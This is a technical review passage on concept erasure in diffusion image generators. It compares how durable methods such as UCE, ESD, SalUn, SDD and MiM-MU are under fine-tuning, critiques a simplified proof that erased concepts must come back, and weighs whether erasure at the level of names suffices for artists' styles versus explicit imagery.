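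Concepts removed with UCE hardly returned on any task, though UCE had left about two-thirds of the unsafe content in place, so there was little of it to bring back. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because it directly maps the concept's name to a more general one within the cross-attention layers. Editing those layers is not enough to make a method stable. When they varied which layers ESD trained, training all the weights gave only slightly more protection than training cross-attention alone.

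Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on MiM-MU. They erased the style "Abstractionism" and fine-tuned the edited models on a random subset of the benchmark that excluded this style. The figures are unlearning accuracies, so a fall means the style is coming back.

| Passes through the new data | MiM-MU | SalUn | SDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 11% | 42% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% | 31% |
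| 6 | 86% | 7% | 1% |
| 8 | 86% | 13% | 23% |

After eight passes, the style appeared in 14% of MiM-MU's pictures, compared with 87% of SalUn's and 77% of SDD's. When the new data contained only ordinary photographs of the benchmark's objects, the differences nearly vanished, as MiM-MU and SDD both fell to 90% and SalUn to 82%. Perhaps pictures in other styles retrain the model to act on style names in general, which would bring back the removed style.

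MiM-MU's advantage on the random subset is large, but the test covers only one style. The measurements are also unsteady, with SDD jumping from 1% to 23% between the sixth and eighth passes. Results also vary between studies. After Suriyakumar and colleagues erased Iron Man with SalUn and SDD, he returned in only 10% of pictures. They also found that ESD rebounded more when it had erased more concepts at once, so a test with a single style may be easy.

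MiM-MU's stability does not establish that the style is gone. UCE was the most stable method under fine-tuning, yet in the experiments by Lu and colleagues it was the easiest to reverse with an input found by search, which recovered the concept in 71% of images. A method can durably break the link between a concept's name and its images while leaving the model able to produce them. Testing MiM-MU with prompts that don't name the style would help to show whether it removed the style or only the link to its name.

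Suriyakumar and colleagues also argue from a simplified model that some resurgence is inevitable. Their model predicts noise by multiplying the noisy image by a matrix. They represent the concept as a set of directions in image space, and erasure is complete when the model predicts no noise in those directions. They conclude that fine-tuning undoes the erasure whenever its gradients overlap with the concept's directions.

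The model's weights do change in this way, but the change need not bring back the concept. Let P be the projection onto the concept's directions, so that complete erasure means PW = 0. With the noise levels used earlier, the gradient of the squared error, restricted to those directions, is

−2σₜ · P

This is the same whatever the fine-tuning pictures show, because the added noise has a component in every direction and the model learns to remove it. If the pictures have no component in the concept's directions, the model learns to treat everything there as noise, so it would delete the concept from an image rather than restore it. The experiments are convincing evidence that the concept resurges, but this proof doesn't explain why.

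### When cutting the link is enough

Defenders of name-level erasure can reply that it covers how people actually use a generator, and that the drawbacks of going further outweigh the benefits. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that edits like UCE's suit concepts tied to particular words, such as a celebrity's name, and contrast these with unsafe content.

The reply is fairly convincing for an artist's style, which people usually request by name and which rarely appears unprompted. Some requests will still get through, such as those that give a painting's title. But removing the ability altogether wouldn't stop a determined user either, because anyone with the weights and some of the artist's pictures can train a model to produce the style, even if it never could before.

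Going further could also harm other artists' styles. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch, and find that destructive methods tend to affect related concepts more. A developer who wants to stop imitation of one living painter has little reason to accept this side effect.

The reply is much weaker for explicit imagery, which can appear when nobody asked for it and is just as harmful whether or not the user named the concept. Violence and the other unsafe categories raise the same difficulty. UCE cuts links durably, but it still left unsafe content in 65% of images from prompts that tend to produce it. SDD, whose loss most resembles MiM-MU's, damaged the model so badly on this task that Suriyakumar and colleagues excluded its results. Cheng and colleagues' main experiments cover styles, objects, and breeds or species, so they provide no evidence that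 MiM-MU would do better.

Removing an ability need not cost much retention in principle. Suppose that a share r of the original model's images for a prompt c show the concept. The least disruptive way to remove them is to drop those images and keep the others in their old proportions, which changes the distribution by

KL(q(x|c) ‖ p(x|c)) = −log(1 − r)

An ideal edit would change the output distribution by only 0.01 nats for a prompt that shows the concept 1% of the time, compared with 1.6 nats for one that shows it 80% of the time. It would therefore change the outputs for unrelated prompts very little, even while removing the concept from all of them. The heavy losses from gradient ascent and STEREO reflect the limits of current methods for editing shared weights, and better methods might lose less.

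Such an edit would also have to change the unprompted distribution p(x), which MiM-MU deliberately holds fixed as its target. For explicit imagery, a developer would at least need to replace that target with one that excludes the concept and train on many prompts besides the concept's name. Even then, someone else's routine fine-tuning might bring the images back. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the original developer or the person who fine-tuned the model should be responsible for the harm.
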